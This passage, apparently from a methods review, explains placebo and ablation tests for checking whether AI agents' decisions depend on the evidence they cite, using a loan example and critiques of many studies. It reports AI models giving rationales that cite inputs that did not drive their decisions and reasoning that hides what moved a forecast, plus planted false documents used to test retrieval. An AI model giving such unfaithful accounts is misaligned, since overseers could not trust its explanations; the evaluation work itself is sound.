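Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, made changes that they considered irrelevant in 3,000 short scenarios about lending, hiring and similar decisions. They swapped names, the prestige of sources, and positive for negative wording. Their flip rate is the share of N scenarios in which the decision f changes between the original xᵢ and the edited version xᵢ′:

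FR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

Here 1[·] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise. Some flips occur no matter what the tester changes, so Basu and Chakraborty also used 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. They treated the flip rate for those pairs, about 5%, as the baseline.

People can disagree about whether an edit is inert. In one example, an investment recommendation comes either from a leading bank's top analyst or from an amateur investor's blog, while the company's figures stay the same. A changed decision is counted as a bias, but giving the analyst's view some weight seems reasonable. Rewording the small print on a bank statement is a safer edit.

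Inert edits are also useful alongside a donor swap, because a stranger's statement differs from the applicant's in wording as well as salary, and wording alone can have a large effect. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measured how much agents' results varied when prompts were re-run and when they were reworded. For one small Llama model, rewording produced about 58 times as much variation as re-running. If a donor swap changes 8% of decisions and re-runs change 1%, the salary could explain the difference. If rewording the applicant's own statement also changes 8%, the salary probably isn't the cause.

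### Why the approval rate is the wrong statistic

Comparing the share of applications that an agent approves before and after a donor swap doesn't show whether its decisions depend on the swapped document. Suppose 100 people apply for the same loan, and 30 of their bank statements justify approval. An agent that judges perfectly from the statements alone approves 30 people. The tester then shuffles the statements among the files. There are still 30 good statements, so the agent approves 30 people again, although many of them are different people. Its approval rate stays the same, as it also would for an agent that never opened a statement.

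Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, found the same problem in the software that runs language models. Engineers often check a new setting by confirming that the model's benchmark accuracy hasn't changed. One setting saves memory by storing the model's record of the text at lower precision. Compared with a reference run on 3,380 questions, it turned 63 wrong answers into right ones and 61 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy hardly changed. Rane therefore counted flips. The setting flipped 3.36% of answers, while sending the same questions in a different order, with nothing relevant changed, flipped 1.72%. Rane subtracted the second rate from the first and called the difference the excess flip rate.

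The same subtraction works for a donor swap. The perfect reader's decision changes when a good statement replaces a bad one or vice versa, which happens with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Its decision never changes when the tester re-runs the same file. Suppose another agent also approves 30% of applicants, but ignores the file and chooses them at random. Its decision changes in 42% of swaps and in 42% of re-runs. The excess flip rate is therefore 42% for the perfect reader and zero for the random agent.

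The excess flip rate has a simple relation to the definition of dependence. The lending numbers above and the derivation below are this text's own. Take a single case x with two possible decisions, and let p(e) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, E = e) be the probability of approval when the file contains statement e. If the tester runs the agent once with e and once with e′, the decisions differ when it approves one file and refuses the other:

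F(e, e′) = p(e)[1 − p(e′)] + p(e′)[1 − p(e)]

For two runs on the same file, this becomes F(e, e) = 2p(e)[1 − p(e)]. Subtracting the average of the two re-run rates from the swap rate leaves

F(e, e′) − ½[F(e, e) + F(e′, e′)] = [p(e) − p(e′)]²

For any two statements, then, the excess flip rate is the square of the gap between the two approval probabilities. If the tester draws both statements independently from the donor pool, the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance:

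Excess flip rate = 2 × Var[P(Y = 1 | X = x, E)]

The random agent always approves with probability 0.3, so the variance is zero. The perfect reader approves with probability 1 for 30% of statements and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.21 and the excess flip rate is 42%. The statement reader described earlier approves with probability 0.96 on a good statement and 0.05 on a bad one. Its decisions change about 44% of the time under a swap and 9% in re-runs, for an excess of 35%. If the agent can also refer a case to a human, the excess for two statements is half the sum of the squared differences in the probabilities of the three decisions.

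The formula implies that the tester should re-run the placebo file as well as the real one. Suppose an agent approves with probability 0.6 on the real statement and 0.9 on the donor's. Its decisions change 42% of the time under the swap and 48% of the time between re-runs of the real file, so subtracting only the real file's rate would give an excess of minus 6 percentage points. Decisions change only 18% of the time between re-runs of the donor's file, so the average re-run rate is 33% and the excess is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 difference between the two approval probabilities.

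Squaring also makes weak dependence hard to detect. If a good statement raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, the excess flip rate in the example is only 1.7%. A lopsided donor pool lowers the excess too. If 95% of its statements justify approval, even a perfect reader has an excess flip rate of only 9.5%, because most swaps replace one good statement with another. The tester can avoid this by choosing donors from the other side of the threshold, so that a perfect reader's decision changes every time.

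The approval rate is still the right statistic for a presentation effect. Adding any statement makes the attachment agent more likely to approve, so it will approve more often with a placebo than with no statement. Aggarwal measures how often models answer, which suits a test of whether a panel makes them answer more often. But equal rates with real and fabricated panels would not show that the models ignore the numbers, because they might answer different questions with each panel.

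### A protocol with five arms

The full test has five arms, each of which is a version of the same case.

| Arm | What the lending agent receives | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The applicant's own statement | Gives the decision that the rationale explains |
| Placebo | A donor's statement, edited to fit the file | Shows whether decisions follow the content |
| None | The file without a statement | Shows what the agent does without the input, including what it decides from prior knowledge |
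| Null re-run | An exact copy of the real or placebo file | Measures changes due to chance |
| Positive control | A statement on which the salary stops and the account is empty | Shows whether the test can detect dependence |

*From Evidence to Action* includes two of these arms. The researchers withheld one decisive record from agents in 43 cases. For 22 of those cases, they also made a version in which an altered field ruled out the action. They kept the task and tools the same.

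A positive control needs checking before use. Degli Esposti (2026), in *Calibrating the Instrument*, tested 120 simulated residents of an invented town with messages about its water supply, ranging from very good news to very bad, and a placebo message on an unrelated subject. One message was supposed to be mildly positive, but the simulated residents reacted as if it were bad news. Degli Esposti reread the message and found that it dwelt on unsolved problems and made the town council sound passive. Without the other messages for comparison, this reaction could have looked like a fault in the simulation.

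The result of a positive control placed in the statement can also be ambiguous. If the agent approves the loan even though the salary has stopped, it may be ignoring the statement, or it may be saturated, meaning it approves everything. The tester can distinguish the two by adding a line to the lender's policy that suspends all new loans, because a saturated agent will still approve the loan.

With the arms ready, the test goes as follows.

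1. State the claim so that the results could contradict it. "For applicants who ask for a loan with repayments of £700 a month, approval depends on the salary shown on the bank statement" names the cases, the decision and the input. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises testers to specify before comparing conditions which decisions should stay the same and which may change.

2. Build all five arms for every case. Choose donors at random from those on the other side of the threshold, and read a sample of the finished files to confirm that each contains what it should.

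3. Run every file from the beginning of the task, in random order, with the same model version and settings. If the tester reuses notes from an earlier run, they may still contain the old salary. Measure the re-run rate for the model under test, because it varies widely. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran identical prompts at a temperature of zero on models that judge other models' answers, and found flip rates from 0.13% for one model to between 5% and 10% for another. A single pair of re-runs is also not enough. Rane found that pairs of identical runs disagreed on anywhere from 25 to 62 of the 3,380 questions. With the quietest pair as the baseline, Rane's test rejected a configuration that had not changed at all, so Rane recommends at least three runs.

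4. Define the outcome, including what happens to failed and unreadable runs. Aggarwal dropped runs in which the connection to the model failed, but counted unreadable answers as decisions not to commit. This mattered for one model, which seemed never to commit but had given unreadable output in 75% of its runs. Changing which phrases the software accepted as a decision moved some individual results by as much as 100 percentage points.

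5. Fix the decision rule before the first run. Rane's rule has three verdicts, and it adapts easily to agents. The tester chooses the smallest excess flip rate that would matter and calculates a confidence interval for the observed one. If the whole interval is above the margin, the decision depends on the statement. If the whole interval is below it, and the agent did respond to the suspended-loans policy, any dependence is too small to matter in these cases. Anything else is inconclusive. Before settling on the margin, the tester should work out how agents that understand nothing would score. Aggarwal had set a target of +42 on a measure of truthfulness for a model trained to decline unanswerable questions, and later found that a model which declined every question would have scored +50.

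## What have placebo designs found in AI systems?

Researchers have run placebo tests on several kinds of AI system, but few of these tests examine whether a decision depends on the content of a cited input, which is what the lender's auditor wants to know. Some measured a decision, while others measured a model's report about itself or its performance on a task. Aggarwal's experiments with market panels come closest to the auditor's question.

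### Real and fabricated market panels

When asked one of Aggarwal's unpredictable questions, such as whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days, a model could search the web, decline, or commit by giving a probability.

In the first experiment, 12 models committed on 6.5% of 40 cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of prices and technical indicators. Their predictions with the full panel were less accurate than answering "50%" every time. The average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome was 0.281, and it would have been 0.250 if they had always answered "50%".

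With a panel for a different asset, commitment fell to 3.5%, lower than with no panel. These models' commitment therefore depends on whether the panel is for the right asset, not only on whether it looks professional.

The second experiment used donor swaps that the models could not detect. It covered 24 events, each defined by one asset on one date, and each model received each version of the panel once.

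| Panel | What it shows | Commitment, all 12 models | Commitment, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | True prices and two true indicators | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full, real | True prices and a full set of true indicators | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full, indicators replaced | True prices, with six indicators from an earlier date | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full, everything replaced | The asset's true name, with every number from another date | 36.8% | 40.3% |

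Across all 12 models, replacing the indicators raised commitment by 0.7 percentage points (90% interval −2.1 to 3.1), and replacing everything lowered it by 0.8 (−4.5 to 2.7). Both results pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The main text calls this margin pre-specified, but according to an appendix, Aggarwal chose it after seeing the estimate. In a further run with seven models and 48 new events, replacing the indicators raised commitment by 2.6 points (−0.7 to 5.9), with an interval that extends slightly beyond the margin.

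The thin panel shows the current price, recent price changes, a momentum indicator and a measure of trading volume, so Aggarwal is misleading in sometimes describing it as no panel. The same thin panel was the fullest panel in a third experiment, where it raised commitment on questions about cryptocurrency prices from 9.4% to 34.7%. The 13-point gap between the thin and full panels therefore measures the effect of adding more indicators, and probably understates the effect of having a panel. In a separate test on 16 cryptocurrency events, seven models committed 0.0% of the time with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

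The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. The three Claude models account for about 10 of the 13 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B never committed with the thin panel and committed 4–17% of the time with a full one. Four models never committed, although one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave unreadable output. The remaining three, two from OpenAI and one from the Gemma family, committed 88–100% of the time whichever panel they were given. If a model always makes the same decision, the real and fabricated panels will look equivalent.

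The two OpenAI models committed every time in the second experiment, but they don't always commit without a panel. In the third experiment, the same 12 models committed on only 9.4% of cryptocurrency questions when they had no panel. If two of them had always committed, the rate would have been at least 16.7%. Even a thin panel therefore seems to have been enough to make the OpenAI models commit every time. The second experiment could not show this effect because it had no arm with the question alone.

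A model's responsiveness can also vary from one set of cases to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of the real full panels in the second experiment but on none of the unanswerable questions in the third, even with the fullest panel there. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% in the second experiment and 86.1% in the third. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent that resists empty evidence on one set of cases will resist it on another.

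Poor reading does not explain these results. When Aggarwal asked the 12 models 864 questions that the panels did answer, the models declined none and made one mistake in their 859 answers.

### Do the models ignore the numbers?

Models could use the numbers and still commit equally often on real and fabricated panels. The fabricated numbers are real readings for the same asset on other dates, so the fabricated panels probably contain about the same mix of strong and weak signals as the real ones. A model that commits only when the momentum indicator is extreme would commit about equally often on both, but on different events, just as shuffling bank statements among loan applicants changes who gets a loan without changing the approval rate.

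The equal averages show that a panel can raise commitment even when it isn't true. This is enough for Aggarwal's main argument, because even a true panel could not justify a confident answer to these questions. But the averages don't establish that the models, like the attachment agent, respond only to the presence of a document.

Some evidence suggests that the models do use the numbers. When different models committed to a prediction on full panels in the first experiment, they made the same prediction about 90% of the time, and their predictions tended to follow recent price momentum. One model justified a prediction from a fabricated panel by saying that Bitcoin was "in a confirmed downtrend" and citing indicators from the wrong date. That rationale is weak evidence by itself, because a model can cite numbers that did not affect its decision.

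The Claude models provide a better clue that the indicators affected decisions. They committed 11 points more often when the indicators came from another date than when they were real (90% interval 4 to 18). Both panels had the same layout and the same true prices, so models that ignored the indicators should have committed equally often on both. Aggarwal takes the difference as a sign that fabricated evidence can be more seductive than real evidence. A simpler explanation is that the models read the indicators and the other dates happened to supply more striking ones. However, Aggarwal singled out these three models after seeing which ones responded. They also committed equally often on real panels and on panels with everything replaced, though that comparison was too imprecise to rule out an 11-point difference in either direction.

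A better test would compare decisions event by event and calculate the excess flip rate. That requires re-runs of identical panels, but this experiment ran each model on each panel only once. The test should also record the direction of the prediction. If a swap turns a 70% chance of a rise into a 30% chance, the model has committed both times, but a client following its advice would do the opposite after the swap.

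### Placebo instructions

Placebos can also replace part of an agent's instructions. When Aggarwal told the models to classify each question as knowable or unknowable before acting, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. With a placebo instruction of the same length, which told the models to be thorough and diligent, commitment was 47.6%. Most of the 44-point fall therefore came from the real instruction's content, and at most a small part came from adding text.

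The placebo raised commitment for some models, perhaps because they interpreted diligence as using the data provided. The average fall of 6 points therefore combines increases and decreases. An instruction unrelated to effort would have been a better placebo.

The responses to the real instruction also suggest that the models can recognise an unpredictable question. With the full panel, they classified the question as unpredictable 90% of the time. Across the runs with the full panel and with no panel, they committed on only 4 of the 910 questions they had classified as unpredictable.

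Aggarwal then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to decline such questions. The 540 training examples were mostly about dice, coins and timers. Half of the unanswerable ones included a detailed but useless panel. Matching examples included a panel that settled the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel. After training, the model never committed to an answer on the 40 original cases, and it still answered every question that the panels could settle.

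All the unanswerable test questions were about the future, so the model might have learned to decline any question about the future. To check, Aggarwal wrote 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether a 25-minute alarm would ring before the hour, and 54 unanswerable ones about the present, such as what a covered die shows. The model declined none of the answerable questions and all of the unanswerable ones. The training was less reliable when the prompt left no room for reasoning before the answer. With such prompts, the model from one run with a slightly smaller training set answered all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and weather.

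In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) used a placebo to find out why reminders change how an agent trades. Their agents traded one simulated asset for 200 days. Each agent's initial instructions described an investment style, and the researchers assigned each style a target share of cash. In one arm, a short reminder of the style followed each day's market data. The placebo arm replaced the reminder with a legal notice of the same length, which included the line "Past performance does not guarantee future results". If reminders work only because they come last in the prompt, the legal notice should have the same effect.

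The researchers ran this test on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a flat market, with five runs for each of three styles. The cautious agent, whose target was 100% cash, held 9.7% with no added text, 5.0% with the legal notice and 27.0% with the reminder. The aggressive agent missed its 20% target by an average of 18.8 percentage points with no added text, 19.1 with the notice and 30.0 with the reminder. The reminder brought the cautious agent closer to its target and moved the aggressive one further away. The notice had a smaller effect on both.

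When Safder and colleagues pooled the styles, the opposite effects cancelled out. In the pooled tests, the reminder did not differ significantly from the legal notice (p = .72) or from no added text (p = .89). The notice did differ significantly from no added text (p = .041), because it made every agent slightly worse. A reader who saw only these tests would conclude that only the legal notice changed the agents' trading.

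The results for each style make more sense, but they are imprecise. With five pairs of runs, the researchers' test cannot give a p-value below .0625, however large the effect. The researchers describe the reminder's effects as ten times larger than the placebo's, but this is true only of the aggressive agent. For the third, balanced style, the placebo notice had the larger effect.

This study also shows that an agent's written reasons can match its assigned style more closely while its cash holdings move further from their target. Safder and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each style from the agents' reasons. In a related experiment with three runs per style, daily reminders raised the classifier's average confidence that the aggressive agent was following its assigned style from 49.5% to 93.5%. Over the same runs, the agent's average distance from its cash target grew from 20.2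 to 32.9 points.

### Placebo labels for model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels affect such judges when the texts stay the same. Five small open-weight models chose the better of two summaries or declared a tie. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so the judges had little reason to prefer either. Labels attributed each summary to a language model or an older summarising program. Some labels were true and others were flipped. The placebo was a badge that looked credible but gave no information about the summary.

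This design measures both a decision and its explanation. To measure the decision, Tapwal and colleagues calculated what share of the verdicts that changed when labels appeared moved towards the summary the label favoured. With the placebo badge, the share was about 1.00 for three of the five judges.

The score measures the direction of the changes, not how many there were, so a score of about 1.00 doesn't mean that the badge determined every verdict. If the badge changed one verdict in a thousand, and that verdict moved towards the favoured summary, the score would still be about 1.00. The placebo score is also hard to interpret because the paper's formula defines a favoured summary only for true and flipped labels.

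The scores for the informative labels, 1.00 when true and about zero when flipped, also raise doubt about whether the judges were following the labels. If they were, both scores should be high, since flipping the labels also flips which summary the labels favour. The pattern would make more sense if labels of any kind pushed verdicts towards the same summary, which would be a presentation effect, or if flipped labels had little effect on verdicts.

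Tapwal and colleagues also report that, when the verdict stayed the same, labels changed the explanations by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite in meaning). Those figures are hard to believe for two short explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. In the paper's tests of wordier or more confident summaries, the same measure gave 0.08 to 0.28.

The most useful finding is that a change of procedure made judges much less sensitive to labels. Judges that gave a verdict straight away changed it 76–85% of the time when they saw flipped labels and then the true ones. Judges that first wrote notes with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, changed their verdict only 5–22% of the time. Without labels, judges using the second procedure also recognised 82–94% of the equivalent pairs as ties, whereas those using the first almost never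 did. Almost any cue can sway a judge that picks a winner between two equal summaries, so these rates probably overstate how much labels matter when one summary is clearly better. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these results.

### A tool that does nothing

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) came closer to the medical placebo by giving models a sham remedy and asking how they felt. Four models current as of October 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With every tool call, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was described as clearing the model's internal state and restoring it to a baseline, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

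After a model used the sham tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39). The fall ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, which had reported little strain to begin with, to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In other runs, a neutral tool that checked the system's status replaced the sham tool, and ratings fell by between 0.00 and 0.57 after its use.

The models chose when to use these tools, which complicates the comparison. The sham tool's description included an instruction to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The neutral tool's description did not mention strain. Comparing whole runs avoids this problem, because Szeider decided which tool each run had. As the rejections accumulated, average ratings rose less in the runs with the sham tool for all four models. The difference was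 large for Grok 4 (1.26 points against 2.78) but small for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.62 against 0.75).

Szeider also tested the tool's description and the message it returned separately. The soothing description with a neutral message lowered ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the soothing description and message together. A neutral description with the soothing message had no effect on GPT-5.1, a smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4, and about the same effect on Gemini. In another version, Szeider told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. Ratings still fell for Gemini and Grok after they used the tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it altogether.

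Szeider gives two interpretations of these self-reports. The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset. Or the description may have changed something in the models' processing, which they then reported accurately, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. The experiment cannot distinguish the two. In either case, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going, because no run succeeded. Szeider suggests testing agents' reports of confidence in the same way, for instance by showing the agent a meaningless message that calibration is complete. A lender could try this before relying on its agent's stated confidence about an applicant.

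### Explanations and signals from the wrong case

Some placebo tests check whether a system performs worse when its inputs come from the wrong case. Lukassen and colleagues used this kind of donor swap with two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged whether the error in a program's forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was small, medium, large or very large. They always saw the forecast, its inputs, figures showing how much each input had contributed, and the program's overall accuracy. Sometimes they also saw a written explanation, either of that forecast or of the forecast for a different week.

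The judges were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with one from another week. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the test was very unlikely to find an effect because the written explanation only restated figures the judges already had. The task may also have been too hard for them. The error was medium in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge that always answered "medium" would have scored 48.3%, better than any of the three groups. A positive control, such as an explanation that stated the true error, would have shown whether the judges could use an explanation.

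The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. That may be right, but the increases are small, and the one for the wrong explanation narrowly missed significance (p = .051).

The researchers' largest effect came from an experiment without a placebo. When they corrupted the forecasting program's inputs, judges recognised the forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% with one. Showing judges explanations from other weeks would have helped to show whether the content of the explanations reassured them or whether any explanation would have.

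Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, tested a system for trading shares. They hid the names of large American companies, had language models score the companies, and used a second model to combine the scores into a prediction for each company. To test whether these predictions contained a real signal or were an artefact of leaked information, they shuffled the predictions among the companies, leaving prices and trading costs unchanged.

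With the shuffled predictions, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004. A simple strategy of buying the 20 highest-ranked shares lost money with both the real and the shuffled predictions, and its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from −1.17 to −1.48.

Jeon and Lee acknowledge that this test does not exclude every kind of leakage, but it gives almost no evidence about leakage at all, so it cannot serve their purpose. Shuffling destroys any link between a prediction and its company, including a link that comes from leaked information. If a language model had recognised a company despite the hidden name and remembered how its shares performed, shuffling would have removed that advantage too. The test also does not show whether the language models used the news and prices they received, because the shuffle came after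 the models had produced their output. Testing that would require a donor swap at the start, putting one company's news into another company's file.

Yu, Li and You (2025) dealt with leakage more directly in *LiveTradeBench* by having 21 language models manage portfolios for 50 days using live prices and news, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training. They report that some models adapted their decisions to live signals. Profits alone would not show this, since an agent that ignored the news could still do well in a rising market.

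A delayed signal would be a suitable placebo. The tester would give the agent last month's news under today's date, keep the prices current, and compare its allocations with those it makes from today's news. The tester would have to choose the old stories carefully, because the agent could spot a report of a surge in a share that has just fallen as easily as it could spot a panel for the wrong asset.

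## What does removing an input show?

Input ablation means removing or masking an input and observing whether the decision changes. It takes less work than a placebo test, because the tester doesn't have to find a donor document and edit it to fit. The lender's tester could do it in four ways:

- Delete the bank statement and run the agent on the rest of the file, then restore the statement and delete the credit report, and so on. This is leave-one-out ablation.
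- Mask part of a document, for instance by blacking out the salary but leaving the page in the file.
- Delete all the evidence that the rationale doesn't cite, and keep only the cited documents along with the instructions, the lending policy and the loan request. This is keep-only ablation.
- Replace the statement with irrelevant text of the same length.

The tester then compares the agent's decisions with those it makes on the original file, using null re-runs to allow for chance.

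Two measures summarise the results. Let x be the whole file, r the cited evidence, and y the decision that the agent makes on the whole file:

Comprehensiveness = P(y | x) − P(y | x without r)

Sufficiency = P(y | x) − P(y | r only)

High comprehensiveness means that the agent is much less likely to make the same decision without the cited evidence. A sufficiency score near zero means that the cited evidence is enough to produce the decision by itself, so a low score is better, despite the name. Both measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which people marked the passages that support each answer.

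Suppose the credit-report agent, which accepts either a sound bank statement or a sound credit report, cites only the statement. It approves with probability 0.96 on the whole file, on the file without the statement, and on the statement alone. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are both zero, because the statement was enough for approval but not necessary. The postcode agent also scores zero on comprehensiveness, but keep-only ablation removes the postcode, so that agent may well change its decision.

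Keep-only ablation can also repair a decision. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) asked a model for an answer and an explanation, had a second model delete from the question whatever the explanation did not credit, and then asked the first model again. One experiment used questions containing a user's hint that had already changed the model's answer, which left a lot of room for improvement. The researchers measured how much each part of a question affected the answer and how often the explanations credited it. The correlation between the two rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, the gains were smaller and the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

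The repair would stop the postcode from influencing a loan decision whose rationale doesn't mention it, but it wouldn't show whether a cited statement had any influence, because the statement stays in the file. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting one part of an input can change what the rest means. If the tester deletes an application form that lists two joint applicants, the salary on the statement will look like the household's whole income.

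### Removing news articles from a forecast

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-out ablation on a small model trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question and some retrieved articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that it is right. The researchers removed one article at a time, producing 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts from 354 questions. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities.

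If the written reasoning reflects what drives the forecast, it should change most when the forecast changes most. Sarfati and colleagues compared the wording of the reasoning before and after each removal, using the variation between re-runs of the original prompt as a baseline. Changes in wording were only weakly correlated with changes in the forecast, with a Spearman correlation of 0.215 (a value of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the removals in the same order). Removing the article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 pairs, but in 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between re-runs.

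Sarfati and colleagues describe the 107 cases as stealth influence, but some of them may be noise. They used re-runs to set the noise floor for the reasoning, but a fixed threshold of 5 points for the forecast. If removing an article had no effect and the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, two averages of three runs would still differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time, which matches the observed share (460 of 1,303). Noise in either the reasoning or the forecast measure would also weaken the correlation between them.

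Some evidence suggests that the changes were real. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to estimate whether an answer was correct. In the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. That much agreement would be surprising if the stated probability were only varying at random, although chance differences in the model's confidence between runs could have moved both numbers.

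Comparing stated probabilities can also miss real effects, because the questions are open-ended and each probability refers to whatever answer the model gives. If removing an article makes the model predict a different election winner with the same confidence, the measured change is zero. A tester should record the answer as well as the probability.

### The sources a model names and the sources that move it

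Leave-one-out ablation can also check what a model says about its own sources. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine documents each. The model had to name the document whose removal would affect its decision most. Naphade then removed each document in turn. The model had named the right one on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for random choice. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough for an auditor to rely on.

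Naphade's model had to predict how it would respond to a set of documents it had not seen. This is harder than citing a source, as a rationale does when it cites a bank statement as a reason for approving a loan. The model could predict badly and still cite the documents it used.

The ranking may also have been close to arbitrary, because the most influential document might only have had the largest of nine tiny effects. Naphade reports that all the documents together moved this model's probability of "Yes" by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The documents mattered more than that figure suggests, since the model changed its answer on 12.1% of questions. The figure is also the change in the average probability, from 68.1% to 68.8%, so rises and falls may have cancelled out.

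Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, report a larger mismatch, but only for one worked example. A small model had to say whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two relevant documents out of ten. Faizan and Alharthi then removed each document in turn and scored how much the wording of the answer and the list of citations changed. By their threshold, only one of the two cited documents was influential, but so were seven of the eight documents that the model had not cited.

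The researchers switched ablation off for their full run of 7,405 questions because of the cost, so the study doesn't show how common such mismatches are. The single example is also doubtful. The influence score cannot exceed 1, and it averaged 0.97 across the ten documents, so the lowest-scoring document must have scored at least 0.65. The cited document was labelled "weak" only because the threshold was at least as high as the median score for that question. If removing almost any document rewrites nearly the whole answer, the score is probably measuring changes in wording, and the model might still have said every time that both men were American.

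### Redundant sources

Leave-one-out ablation underestimates the influence of a source when another source can take its place. Removing only the bank statement or only the credit report doesn't change the credit-report agent's decision, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that neither document matters. Removing both would show that the agent needs at least one of them.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measures this problem in long documents, where the same fact can appear in several places, and tests a remedy that works on sets of inputs. Choosing the sets is difficult because ten documents can form 45 pairs and 1,023 sets of any size, and each set needs repeated runs. The lender's tester could instead group the evidence by fact, for example by removing every page that shows the applicant's salary.

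Another option is to remove random sets of passages. Faizan and Alharthi describe a method called ContextCite, which does this and fits a linear model to estimate how much each passage contributes. For example, suppose an agent always approves if the file contains a sound statement or a sound credit report, and never approves otherwise. Each document is present in half of the runs, independently of the other. The agent approves every time the statement is present, and half the time when it is absent, because the credit report is there in half of those runs. The statement's estimated effect is therefore 50 percentage points, whereas leave-one-out ablation would have given zero.

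Removing an input can fail to reveal a strong influence when other inputs repeat the same content. In another of Naphade's experiments, models received up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions when the documents differed and on 69.8% when they paraphrased a single document. The other three models also changed their answers more often with paraphrases. Removing one of ten paraphrases would probably change nothing, even though their shared argument had reversed the decision.

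This matters when a tester uses a planted document as a positive control. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) introduces a score for each retrieved document's influence and tests it by planting false information that leads a model to a wrong answer. The score ranked the poisoned document most influential in 86% of cases. This check is useful, but a planted falsehood is easy to detect because the other documents are unlikely to repeat it. The score might do much worse on a fact that appears in five of them.

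An agent with tools can also find a substitute for whatever the tester removed. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, built an agent that diagnoses chest X-rays using a tool that finds and scores a suspicious region. When they masked the region the tool had chosen, the tool's score did not fall, because it moved to the next-best region and gave that nearly the same score. A lending agent that can query the bank's database might similarly look up the salary there when the statement is missing. The tester has to block that query or remove the salary from the database too.

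### Answers the model already knows

A model's training can also make a document redundant, and the tester cannot delete what the model learned. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied this with a 7-billion-parameter model that searches medical sources, answers exam questions and writes an explanation with citations. They first trained every version to imitate examples from stronger models. They then rewarded one version for correct answers, and another for correct answers only if the sources it cited supported every claim in its explanation.

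Chen and colleagues replaced all the search results with results for other, randomly chosen questions, keeping the number and format the same. In a separate condition, they replaced the content of each result with a message that no relevant information had been found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Normal results | Results for other questions | "No relevant information found" |
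|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.64 | 61.25 | 57.88 |
| Imitation, then rewards for correct answers | 74.56 | 69.38 | 67.75 |
| Imitation, then rewards for correct and faithful answers | 75.12 | 58.50 | 54.63 |

With irrelevant results, accuracy fell by 5.18 points for the model trained on outcomes alone and by 16.62 points for the model also trained for faithfulness. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. Chen and colleagues say the experiment used 800 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 800 gives 74.56%, and the normal scores are identical to the models' averages on much larger test sets. The difference between the models is more certain. With irrelevant results for the same 800 questions, the outcome-trained model scored 10.9 points higher than the other model, although the two were almost equally accurate with normal results.

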